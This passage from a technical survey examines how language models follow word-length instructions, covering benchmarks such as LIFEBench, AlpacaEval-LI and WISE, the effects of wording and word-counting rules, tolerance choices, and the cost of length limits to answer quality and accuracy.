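Some models write out reasoning before they answer, so they can draft a text, count its words and revise it. *LIFEBench* includes examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For a 16-word story, the model wrote 466 words of reasoning, in which it numbered the words of several drafts until one had exactly 16. For a 1,024-word story, it wrote 5,910 words of reasoning and counted sentence by sentence, which was less reliable than counting word by word. For example, it counted the nine words of "It looked like the perfect day for the beach" as ten, and such errors add up over a long text.

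The paper's overall claim that reasoning models follow length instructions best depends largely on o3-mini's results. The table below compares six models with their reasoning counterparts. For Claude and the two Qwen3 models, the counterpart is the same model with reasoning turned on. The other counterparts are separate reasoning models from the same developer.

| Model and reasoning counterpart | "Equal to", without reasoning | "Equal to", with reasoning | "At most", without reasoning | "At most", with reasoning |
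|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 57.8 | 97.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 | 57.7 | 95.6 | 89.9 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro and Thinking Pro | 48.7 | 50.6 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 48.4 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 96.7 | 93.8 |

The reasoning model scored higher on exact lengths in four of the six pairs, but lower on maximums in all six. This may be because a model that plans its answer aims closer to the limit and so exceeds it more often. An evaluator who sets a maximum shouldn't expect reasoning alone to prevent violations.

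### Asking for a plan or a numbered draft

Users can prompt a model that doesn't reason by default to take similar steps. Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) tested two such prompts in *Plan-and-Write*. In one, they told the model to draft a numbered list with one word per line, up to the target number, and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. In the other, they told it to identify the main points, draft, expand and count. A program then extracted only the final version, so the planning didn't count towards the length.

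The researchers compared these prompts with two plain ones on six models, with eight target lengths from 20 to 5,000 words and five attempts at each. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average deviation from the target fell from 14.1% with the better plain prompt to 8.8% with the numbered list. The researchers report that planning helped four of the six models, based on the better of the two planning prompts for each model. The numbered list alone beat both plain prompts for only three. Claude 3 Haiku did worse with the numbered list, deviating by 29.7%, compared with 13.0% with the better plain prompt.

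These summaries were all of one document, Amazon's shareholder letter for 2023, so it is unclear how far the results generalize. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, missed the target by only 2.7% here with a plain prompt, but by 61% on average across LIFEBench's exact-length prompts. The summarization paper also contradicts itself on long texts. According to its results section, most models were more accurate at 500 words or more, but according to its limitations section, accuracy fell beyond 500 words.

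Akinfaderin and colleagues also tried a planning prompt on stories, but the plain prompt was more accurate for five of the six models. For one of those five, planning raised the average deviation from 20% to 84%. The story prompt asked for an outline but not a numbered list of words, so this experiment doesn't show whether numbering would help with fiction.

A detailed outline can help models a great deal with very long texts. In another experiment in *LIFEBench*, the researchers wrote outlines in the style of a table of contents and had four models refine the prompt with them before writing 8,192 words. GPT-4o mini's Length Score rose from 1.7 to 71.9, and DeepSeek-V3's reached 76.4. An outline breaks a long text into shorter sections, which reduces the need to track the total. But because people wrote these outlines, the gain doesn't show what the models could have achieved with their own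 plans.

### Telling the model how much it has written

A more direct remedy is to count for the model. Xiao and colleagues pause the model at the end of each sentence, insert a short note with the number of words or tokens so far, and let it continue. The prompt explains the notes. They go between sentences so that they don't break up an idea.

For Qwen3-8B's summaries of government reports, the share within 10 words of the target length rose from 6.1% to 47.5%, and the average error fell from 61 words to 21. An LLM judge scored their quality almost the same, 4.93 against 4.95. For biographies, the share within 10 words rose from 8.6% to 73.7%. Markergen, an earlier method that also inserts counts within sentences, was less accurate on both tasks and used about five times as many tokens.

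The improvement had exceptions, although the paper describes it as consistent. When Qwen3-4B had a target in tokens, feedback brought more responses close to the target but increased the average error, from 58 to 61 tokens for summaries and from 80 to 93 for biographies, so a few responses must have missed by a wide margin. On general questions, the models sometimes gave worse answers to reach the target length, and the researchers used additional training to address this.

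Exceeding a maximum by even 10 words is a violation, so an evaluator who uses feedback should give the models a target somewhat below the limit used in scoring. The method also requires software that can interrupt generation, which is easy to arrange for an open model but often impossible for one available only through a company's interface. As with regeneration, the evaluator has to give every model the same help for the comparison to be fair.

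### Training on length limits

Developers can also train a model to obey limits. Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), the method from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, converts ordinary preference data into examples with limits. Suppose people preferred a 250-word response to a 120-word one. LIFT creates two examples from this pair. In one, the prompt sets a limit of 260 words, which both responses meet, so the longer one stays preferred. In the other, the limit is a random number between 120 and 250, say 180. The longer response breaks this limit, so the shorter one becomes preferred. If people had originally preferred the shorter response, it would stay preferred in both examples.

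The researchers started with 3,200 pairs, dropped 223 in which the responses differed in length by less than 10 words, and made 5,954 new examples from the rest. The longer response was preferred in 1,894 of the original pairs, so the method should reverse the preference in 1,894 examples. The paper reports 1,083, which is probably a mistake because that is the number of pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

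The researchers then trained the base version of Llama 2 70B with DPO on the original pairs, either alone or with the new examples added. They also tested a variant of DPO that penalizes long responses in general.

| Training of Llama 2 70B (base version) | Violation rate on AlpacaEval-LI | Average words with limit | Average words without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 65.8% | 216 | 211 |
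| DPO with a length penalty (stronger setting) | 45.0% | 178 | 187 |
| DPO with LIFT examples | 7.1% | 151 | 220 |

The word counts show why LIFT works better than a general length penalty. After ordinary DPO, the model wrote about as much on average with a limit as without one. The length penalty made its responses shorter whether or not there was a limit. Only the model trained with LIFT wrote at its usual length without a limit and much less with one.

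The researchers also tested tighter limits by multiplying every limit in AlpacaEval-LI by factors from 0.9 down to 0.1. At 0.1, nearly all limits were below 50 words. The LIFT model's violation rate stayed below 10% throughout, while the ordinary DPO model's rose to almost 100%.

LIFT is mainly useful to developers, because evaluators usually can't retrain the models they compare. Training with LIFT raises a model's score on benchmarks that count an answer over the length limit as an automatic loss, even if the answers are no better, as happened with the base version of Llama 3 8B.

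## How much do the wording and the counting rule affect the result?

Two evaluators can set the same limit but measure different violation rates because they phrase the limit differently or count words differently. AlpacaEval-LI puts the limit before the request ("using 180 words or less"). *LIFEBench* puts it on a separate line after the request ("Your answer must be at most 180 words long"). Each benchmark uses essentially one phrasing, so neither can show how much the phrasing matters.

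### Twelve ways to ask for N words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, varied only the phrasing. Their test suite, WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation), has 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, each with an exact target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models from seven providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, answered each request three times under each wording. A program counted the words in everything the model wrote. Compliance is the share of responses with exactly the target number of words.

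The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose saved responses averaged about three words even when the target was twelve. The researchers couldn't rule out a fault in the way they extracted the text.

The table combines three experiments. The last column gives the difference from the score for "Answer using exactly N words" in the same experiment. That plain wording scored 49.5% and 49.2% in the two experiments with eleven models, and 54.9% in the one with nine.

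| Instruction | Models | Compliance | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 11 | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 11 | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 9 | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 11 | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 11 | 39.0% | −10.4 |
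| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 11 | 36.9% | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 11 | 34.0% | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 9 | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 11 | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 11 | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N. | 11 | 18.7% | −30.5 |

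Negative phrasing can't explain these results. The models followed the convoluted, negative instruction "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" as well as the plain one. Compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% under a positive instruction that ends with the number.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to a mixture of length, the position of the number, negation and sentence structure. A simpler pattern also fits the whole table: losses are smallest for instructions that contain "exactly N words", larger for those that contain "N words" without "exactly", and largest for the four that end in a bare number. The most useful comparison is between the two longer positive instructions. They are about equally long, and the number comes only two words later in one than in the other, but compliance differs by 11.5 points. Separating the number from the word "words" may therefore matter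 more than placing it late. However, this pattern was found after the fact, in a dozen wordings that also differ in other ways. An instruction such as "The total length of your answer should be exactly N words" would help to test it.

Five people checked whether six of the wordings meant the same thing. One was the plain wording, and the other five told the model to avoid or exclude other lengths. For each wording, at least 18 of 20 judgments were that it required exactly N words. All 20 judgments agreed on this for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet that wording still lowered compliance by 12.2 points. The check didn't include the positive instruction that ends with the number, although its meaning is hard to mistake.

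### A different wording, a different winner

Wording affects some models more than others, so it can change their ranking. Under "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth as its compliance dropped from 80.7% to 24.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place with 41.7%. Of the model pairs without a tie, 24.1% changed order. Some models responded to this wording by answering as briefly as possible. Asked for the chemical symbol for gold in five words, GPT-5.5 wrote only "Au".

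Few evaluators would phrase a limit that way, but an ordinary wording also changed the winner. In the nine-model experiment, Opus scored 80.7% with the plain instruction and 35.7% with the positively worded one that ends with the number. Sonnet scored 59.3% and 60.0% respectively, so it again moved into first place and Opus dropped to fifth.

Some pairs of models would change order even if the wording stayed the same, because models don't give the same answer every time. Zhan and colleagues ran the plain instruction twice with the same eleven models, and in their published results 5 of the 55 pairs (9.1%) changed order between those runs. When they compared five avoidance and exclusion wordings with the plain one, the share ranged from 7.4% to 24.1%. The lowest share is no higher than repetition alone produced, but the highest is well above it. Chance is very unlikely to explain Opus's loss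 of 45 to 57 points.

### From five words to a few hundred

With an exact target, one extra word is a failure. Zhan and colleagues also asked seven models for answers of 8 to 12 words. Excluding the Gemini model, compliance was 89.4% with a positive instruction, 85.8% with a direct prohibition and 80.6% with an instruction to avoid other lengths, a gap of 8.8 points between best and worst. With exact targets, the same six models had a gap of about 25 points between the plain instruction and "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

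Wording affected some models more than others, which the average doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within the range at least 98.7% of the time under every wording, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate dropped from 73.7% to 49.3%.

None of these tests used a limit of hundreds of words or a simple maximum. Under a maximum, only responses that are too long count as errors. With the plain instruction, 19.3% of responses were too long. With "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", 13.9% were, because most of the additional errors were answers that were too short. That wording had worse compliance overall, but it would have had fewer violations than the plain instruction if the evaluator had scored both as maximums. The other avoidance wordings that end in a bare number would have done worse than the plain instruction on either measure, since 34.6% to 38.4% of their responses were too long.

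The effect of wording also depends on the kind of requirement. When models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with an "avoid" instruction. When they had to answer in JSON, a strict data format, the same switch raised compliance from 13.1% to 20.6%, though one model, GPT-4o mini, accounts for the whole increase.

The WISE results are a reason to test the wording in AlpacaEval-LI, but they don't show how large the effect would be there. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* acknowledges that it used one fixed template and suggests trying others, such as "Keep the response under 100 words". An evaluator could run a few hundred prompts with each of several phrasings and repeat one phrasing to see how much the results vary by chance. The phrasings also need to set the same limit, because a 100-word response satisfies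 "100 words or less" but violates "under 100 words". With the second phrasing, AlpacaEval-LI's baseline would violate the limit on every prompt, because the limit is set to the length of the baseline response.

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, had a model edit how-to questions and recorded which edits led to a response of fewer than 50 words. The resulting guidance for GPT-5 recommends low word counts and warns that a maximum of 100 words often fails. But the 50-word threshold applied whatever limit the prompt stated, so a 90-word answer to a request for at most 100 words counted as a failure. The study's design therefore doesn't support a comparison of wordings.

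### What counts as a word

Even a fixed phrase such as "180 words or less" doesn't define a word. WISE splits the text at spaces and line breaks, much as NIST did for summaries in 2005. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses a tokenizer from NLTK, a widely used language-processing library, and then removes punctuation. *LARFT* uses a search pattern that counts each Chinese character, and each unbroken string of English letters, digits, hyphens and apostrophes, as one word. *Logical AI OS* (2026) describes a checker for mixed Chinese and English text that ignores punctuation and counts each run of letters or digits, but has a separate count for prompts that ask for English words.

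Here is how these rules count the sentence: She didn't like the "well-known" recipe.

| Rule | Units counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting at spaces | She, didn't, like, the, "well-known", recipe. | 6 |
| *LARFT* pattern | She, didn't, like, the, well-known, recipe | 6 |
| Runs of letters or digits | She, didn, t, like, the, well, known, recipe | 8 |
| AlpacaEval-LI function | She, did, n't, like, the, opening mark, well-known, closing mark, recipe | 9 |

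NLTK splits "didn't" into "did" and "n't", which adds a word. The quotation marks add two more. The function is supposed to exclude punctuation, but NLTK rewrites each double quotation mark as a pair of characters that the function doesn't recognize as punctuation.

Suppose the limit is 180 words and a response has 178 by spaces, including four contractions and one phrase in quotation marks. AlpacaEval-LI's function adds one for each contraction and each quotation mark, so it counts 178 + 4 + 2 = 184 and the response automatically loses. Lists can have the opposite effect. If a response has 184 words by spaces, including six hyphens that mark bullet points, and has no contractions or quotation marks, the function leaves out the hyphens and counts 178, so the response passes.

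On AlpacaEval-LI, some of this effect cancels out if the same function measured the answers that set the limits, because a baseline answer with six contractions then got a limit six words higher than its count by spaces. A tested model that writes more informally than the baseline model still faces a small penalty. Gu and colleagues' results imply average overruns of more than ten words, so the counting rule probably accounts for only a minority of violations.

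Splitting at spaces undercounts words joined by a dash or slash without spaces. "Cheap/fast/reliable" counts as one word, so a model that often writes this way can fit more words under the limit. The *LARFT* pattern would count three, but it splits "3.5" and "naïve" into two words each. Any of these rules is usable if the evaluator publishes the code and applies it to every response. An advantage of splitting at spaces is that readers can check the count in an ordinary word processor, though the result may differ slightly.

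### Tokens and Chinese characters

Token limits are harder to apply fairly because each family of models splits text into tokens differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) shows that "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" takes 15 to 18 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. The sentence has 12 words, whether counted by spaces or by AlpacaEval-LI's function.

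They also compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. For essays, technical papers, web pages and code, the average number of characters per token differed by roughly 20% to 50% between the highest and lowest tokenizers, and for numbers and emojis it differed by 100%. If evaluators stop every model at 200 of its own tokens, one model may have room for text that would take another 240 to 300 tokens. The common rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token doesn't solve this. For the most frequent English words, the Claude and Gemini tokenizers fit well over 0.75 words into a token, while the average for words drawn at random from a dictionary database was 0.35 to 0.45.

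Tokens are a sensible unit for limiting computation, since the number of tokens determines how many steps a model takes to write a response. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses them in a version of *LIFEBench* where every limit applies to the model's own token count, and it warns that the scores aren't directly comparable with the original benchmark's. To compare how much text a judge reads, an evaluator should count words or characters, or count tokens with the same tokenizer for all responses.

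Splitting at spaces does not work for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A Chinese version of the example sentence, 她不喜欢那个有名的食谱, would count as one word, although it has 11 characters. *LIFEBench* sets the same numbers for Chinese characters as for English words, so a limit of 128 probably leaves less room for content in Chinese. That could be one reason why most models overran more in Chinese. *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction following, also counts words or characters, depending on the language. To set equally strict limits across languages, an evaluator would have to convert the numbers, for example by measuring a set of translated texts.

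### Headings, Markdown and opening lines

Counting rules differ in how they treat text other than the answer itself, such as an opening line like "Sure, here is a summary in under 150 words:", headings, or a closing word count. WISE counts all of it, including a Markdown heading marker if a space follows it. *Logical AI OS* ignores markup and emojis, and when the prompt asks for an answer in English, it removes some short opening and closing lines in Chinese before counting.

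Counting everything is strict, and a model can fail a length test because of how it presents its answer. In the JSON experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance was 0% under all three wordings. In a published example, it gave what looks like a valid JSON object but wrapped it in Markdown code markers, so it failed the check.

If an evaluator doesn't count headings and opening lines but the judge still reads them, a response can exceed the limit. For example, if a model uses 25 words on them, the judge could read 205 words under a 180-word limit. The safest rule is to count exactly the text that the judge reads. If the evaluator wants to ignore opening lines, a program should delete them from every response before both the count and the comparison. In WISE, openings such as "Here is" appeared in fewer than 0.4% of responses, but those answers were only a few words long, and longer chat responses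 may differ.

### How much tolerance to allow

AlpacaEval-LI's lack of tolerance is hard to defend when reasonable counting rules differ by several words and the model isn't told which one applies. In the example above, the two counts were 178 and 184, a difference of about 3%, so a 5% tolerance would cover it. The prompt would still give the limit as 180 words, but a response would lose for its length only above 189. For short limits, the evaluator should also set a minimum tolerance of perhaps three words, since 5% of a 20-word limit is one word.

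The evaluator should publish the tolerance with the method but leave it out of the prompt, because models could treat it as the real limit. Developers who read the method can still aim for 189 words, but this gains them only nine extra words.

*Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (2025) uses a much larger tolerance, accepting sections within 25% of the length of a human-written reference, counted in tokens. The researchers tried several values on texts by o3-mini. Nearly every text failed with small tolerances and passed with large ones, so they chose a value in between that still showed differences between models. This is a reasonable way to choose a pass mark for a test of length control, but a 25% tolerance is too loose for a comparison meant to remove length bias, because one response could be 1.67 times as long as the other.

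*MaXIFE* replaces the sharp boundary with a curve. If R is the overrun as a share of the limit, the score is

score = max(0, 1 − 20R²)

With a limit of 100 words, a 105-word response scores 0.95, a 110-word response 0.80 and a 120-word response 0.20. Because the score falls gradually, small counting differences have little effect, but a response can still benefit from running slightly over the limit, as with other graded penalties.

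Reporting the violation rate at tolerances of 0%, 5% and 10% shows how much the result depends on the tolerance. A model that runs 3% over the limit in half its responses has a violation rate of 50% with no tolerance and 0% with a 5% tolerance. If another model's rate barely changes between those two tolerances, its overruns are too large for the counting rule to explain.

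## What does a length limit cost in quality and realism?

A length limit can make responses worse or make the comparison less like ordinary use, even if every model obeys the limit and everyone agrees on how to count words. How much it does so depends on the task and on how tight the limit is. On some questions, shorter answers have been more accurate.

### Does a stated limit make a prompt more realistic?

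*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts leave the expected length unclear. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. Someone listening to a voice assistant probably wants fewer words than someone reading on a laptop, but a benchmark prompt doesn't include that context. Adding "300 words or less" to the prompt makes the expected length explicit.

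One objection to stated length limits is that people rarely write them. Only 3 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts state a length, so the length-limited prompts in AlpacaEval-LI are unlike nearly all of the originals. Choosing a suitable length is also part of answering well. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model may write "Canberra" and another may write 150 words about the city's history. If the prompt adds "10 words or less", both will probably write "Canberra", and the evaluator won't see that one of them tends to ramble.

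Commercial practice includes both instructions that leave length to the model and instructions that set a numeric limit. Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude 3, which *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* quotes, asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones, so the model had to judge the length itself. In April 2026, the company tried a 100-word limit on final responses in its programming tool, with an exception for tasks that need more detail, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

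The figure of 3 in 805 is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may leave out the length when they expect the application to set it. But that argument supports only limits that come from a real application. AlpacaEval-LI instead takes its limits from the shortest of three models' answers, so they make the task more definite but not more realistic.

Evaluators choosing a model for a voice assistant therefore have good reason to state the assistant's length limit in their prompts. Those comparing models for people who type ordinary questions should leave at least some prompts without a limit, because these users rely on the model to choose the length.

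### Which tasks can take a limit

*LIFEBench* divides language tasks into four "length paradigms": length-independent, fixed-length, adaptive-length and flexible-length. It tests only flexible-length tasks, which it considers the most suitable for length instructions. The names suggest how a limit would affect each group, and the examples here are illustrations:

| Paradigm | Example | Likely effect of a maximum length |
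|---|---|---|
| Length-independent | Labelling a film review as positive or negative | Removes commentary but leaves the label intact |
| Fixed-length | Writing a haiku | Redundant, or in conflict with the form |
| Adaptive-length | Translating a letter | Turns the translation into a summary if the limit is too tight |
| Flexible-length | Explaining how vaccines work | Changes the level of detail |

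*LIFEBench* applied this idea strictly. It left out yes/no questions and questions answered by a single short fact. It also rejected existing reasoning sets such as GSM8K as too rigid, and instead had GPT-4o write problems that a model can answer with either a bare conclusion or a detailed argument. It removed creative writing prompts that already specified a length or structure.

An evaluator who sets only a maximum length can be less strict about which prompts to include. Questions about a single fact are fine, because the answers fit under almost any limit. Translation is less suitable, because if a faithful translation needs 300 words and the limit is 200, both models must leave content out and the judge has to compare what they omitted.

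The scheme sorts tasks by whether their length can vary, but a task can have a flexible length and still contain information that no answer should omit. Two questions with a 25-word limit show the difference. The first is why the sky is blue:

"Sunlight contains all colours. Air scatters short wavelengths much more than long ones, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky."

This answer has exactly 25 words and covers what the person asked. A longer one could add useful background, such as why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets are red.

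The second question is how to clean mould off bathroom tiles with bleach. A reasonable short answer has two parts:

"Mix one part bleach with ten parts water. Spray the tiles, wait ten minutes, scrub with a brush and rinse well."

"Never mix bleach with ammonia or acidic cleaners, which releases toxic gas. Open a window, and wear gloves and eye protection."

Each part has 21 words, so only half of the 42-word answer fits. A model that gives just the instructions stays within the limit but leaves out the most important warning. Another model might write: "Open a window and never mix bleach with other cleaners. Spray diluted bleach, wait ten minutes, scrub, rinse." That answer has 18 words and is much safer, but it omits the mixing ratio, the gloves and the eye protection.

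Comparing these two short answers is a useful test of which model keeps the most important information when space is scarce. It doesn't show which model would give the better answer with enough room, since both might then include everything. The judge may also prefer the complete cleaning instructions and overlook the missing warning. For questions about medicines, chemicals or electrical work, an evaluator should first check that a safe answer fits under the limit.

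### Where brevity seemed to raise accuracy

A length limit doesn't always make answers worse. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's biographies were more accurate at 100 words than at 500. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger gain on questions with known answers.

Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 (7.7%) on which small models did better than large ones. He then gave these 115 to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt: the original prompt as a control, a brief prompt that asked for a short explanation, and a direct prompt that asked for the answer alone. Nothing cut off responses that ran too long.

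With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The large models' median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that large models write too much on these problems and introduce errors as they elaborate.

The results differ greatly between benchmarks. A positive gap in the table means the small models were ahead of the large ones.

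| Benchmark | Problems | Gap with control prompt | Gap with brief prompt | What the brief prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points | A letter and one sentence |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points | A letter and one sentence |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points | A letter and one sentence |
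| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points | A solution in under 50 words |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points | Yes or no, and why, in 10 words or less |

The three largest changes are on the multiple-choice benchmarks, where the brief prompt, unlike the control prompt, also told the models to answer with a letter. The scoring program searched each response for the chosen option and counted the response as wrong if it found none. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that were easier for the program to read. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but responses to the 115 selected problems could be less typical.

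On BoolQ, by contrast, the control prompt already told the models to answer with only "Yes" or "No", so the "brief" prompt, which allowed 10 words of explanation, let them write more. The lack of a tighter limit is a simpler explanation for the unchanged gap than Hakim's, which is that reading comprehension needs elaboration.

Hakim's choice of problems also favours a large gain. He chose problems on which large models had done badly and small models had done well with the original prompt. Any new wording would change some answers, and here the changes would tend to help the large models and hurt the small ones, even if the wording had nothing to do with length. A third prompt that rephrased the question without asking for brevity would have shown how much of the gain came from this selection.

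The two reversals, on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, rest on 13 and 11 problems. On 13 problems, a lead of 7.7 points is one problem. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the paper's threshold of 70 billion. Hakim acknowledges that he chose the large models partly because they tended to overelaborate, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

The most important missing result is the effect of brevity on the other 1,370 problems. A gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems would raise the large models' accuracy on the full set by

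26.3 × 115 / 1,485 ≈ 2.0 points

An average loss of only 2.2 points on the remaining problems would cancel the gain. The experiment makes it plausible that a word limit helps some models on some easy questions, but it can't show that large models generally do better when they write less.

Making answers too short can also reduce accuracy. With the direct prompt, the models gave no explanation, and the large models' accuracy was 61.7%, 4.8 points lower than with the brief prompt. The small models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower. A short explanation apparently helped the models work out the answer.

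### Short answers to misleading questions

Short answers can be worse when a question has a false premise. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 876 questions based on satirical articles in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. There was no such plan, but in a published example a model named Italy and described a secret agreement.

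The instructions asked for a short answer in about half of the cases, with phrases such as "in a few words", and were neutral or absent in the rest. Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether the response had presented the satirical claim as fact. Asking for brevity reduced performance by a statistically significant amount for 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with drops of up to 20%. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and four others showed no significant effect.

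Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the drop to a lack of room, because a good rebuttal has to identify the false premise, explain the error and supply the correct facts. A full rebuttal does need that room, but a response also passed if the model said it didn't know of any such event. "I know of no such plan" takes only six words, so lack of space can't fully explain the failures. The phrase "in a few words" may instead suggest that the question has a simple answer, leading the model to supply one.

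A limit of 150 words would usually avoid the problem if lack of space were the only cause, but even a fairly generous limit might have some effect if the request for brevity itself encourages models to accept a question's false premise. Le Jeune and colleagues used no word counts, so their experiment can't settle this. An evaluator could test it by asking the same misleading questions with no limit, with limits of 300, 150 and 50 words, and with the phrase "in a few words".

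The models in that experiment were from early 2025 or before, and the researchers excluded reasoning models. Later results from the same company, Giskard, are mixed. In December 2025, it found no statistically significant improvement in factuality between the newest flagship models and their predecessors from 18 months earlier (Giskard, 2025), but *Phare LLM benchmark V2* reports that more capable models do better on the misinformation questions. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether a request for brevity still makes current models more likely to accept false claims.

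### A 100-word limit in a programming tool

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is closer to ordinary use than either experiment, although the company published few details. Claude Code does programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between these actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". The company wanted to make Claude Opus 4.7, its new model at the time, less wordy.

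Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the length limit on April 20. It concluded that the limit, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt code quality.

The drop was small and appeared in one evaluation. Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or give the number of runs, so readers can't judge how much of the 3% could be chance. Two other changes to the product had also caused complaints that spring, and the complaints alone couldn't show which change was responsible. The stronger lesson is that a limit can seem harmless on one set of tasks and still do damage on another, so an evaluator shouldn't conclude from a few dozen chat questions that it is harmless.

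The loss of quality is somewhat surprising because the limit applied to text, not code. One possible reason is that the notes between actions help the model plan and keep track of its work. Anthropic doesn't say whether that was the cause.

### How much of the content remains

A short answer can be entirely correct and still leave out most of what the reader needs, so accuracy alone can miss important omissions. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) measures these omissions more directly for instructions that constrain a response. GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 factual claims from each unconstrained response and checked which also appeared in the constrained one, allowing for paraphrase. Across 192 pairs from three open models, the constrained responses kept 49.8% of the claims on average.

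Length and content didn't shrink at the same rate for every model. The constrained responses from Qwen, one of the three models, kept 38% of the claims in about 27% of the original length, so they were denser than the originals but still omitted most of the information. A limit at half the usual length may therefore remove less than half the content, depending on how well the model can compress.

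These figures come from only eight prompts, and a constraint can disrupt a response in ways other than shortening it, so they don't predict how much a particular word limit would harm a response. The method also counts all claims equally, so in the bleach example, losing the warning about toxic gas would count the same as losing the advice to use a brush. The original response may also contain false claims, and omitting them would improve it.

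An evaluator could adapt the method by having experts list the essential points for each prompt before any model answers. The evaluator would report the share of those points that each model's responses include with and without the limit. A fall from 95% to 93% would suggest that the limit mainly removes extras, whereas a fall from 95% to 60% would mean that it has changed the task. Human preferences are a poor substitute for such a list. People strongly preferred GPT-4 Turbo's longer baseline answers to its concise ones, but this could be because the concise answers left out essential information or because people liked more detail.

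### Hidden reasoning under a visible limit

A word limit normally covers only the text that the judge reads, not the reasoning that many models write first. That reasoning can be far longer than the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote 466 words of reasoning before its 16-word story. Two responses of equal length can therefore take very different amounts of computation.

Every token takes a round of computation, whether or not anyone sees it. As a rough approximation,

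computation ≈ (hidden tokens + visible tokens) × computation per token

Suppose two models of the same size each write a 130-token answer under a 100-word limit, but one first writes 4,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. The reasoning model performs 4,130 rounds of computation and the other performs 130, a ratio of about 32 to 1. The amount of computation also depends on model size. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer uses about 3.6 times as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter model that answers directly.

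A model without separate reasoning has to work out a hard problem in its visible answer, so a tight limit leaves it less room to calculate as well as to explain. A reasoning model can calculate first and then report the result in a sentence, so it loses only the explanation. In Hakim's experiment, accuracy fell when models had to answer without any explanation, but none of the seven models reasoned separately. A reasoning model's accuracy would probably have fallen less.

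*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* mentions among its limitations that some models may benefit from longer responses because more tokens allow more computation. If so, a limit on the visible response removes a real advantage from these models along with any length bias, while models with hidden reasoning keep that advantage.

Whether this is unfair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Hidden reasoning is a legitimate way to improve a 100-word reply for someone who only reads the reply. But a company that pays for every token or needs a reply within two seconds also cares about the reasoning, so an evaluation for that company should report total tokens, cost and waiting time next to the win rate, or give every model the same total budget.

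The evaluator should also fix and report each model's reasoning setting. Claude Code lets users set the model's reasoning effort independently of any limit on the answer. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users were waiting too long. Its internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium effort, but users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change in April. If an evaluator compares one model at high effort with another at medium, the comparison is unequal even when both have the same word limit.

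### Choosing the size of the limit

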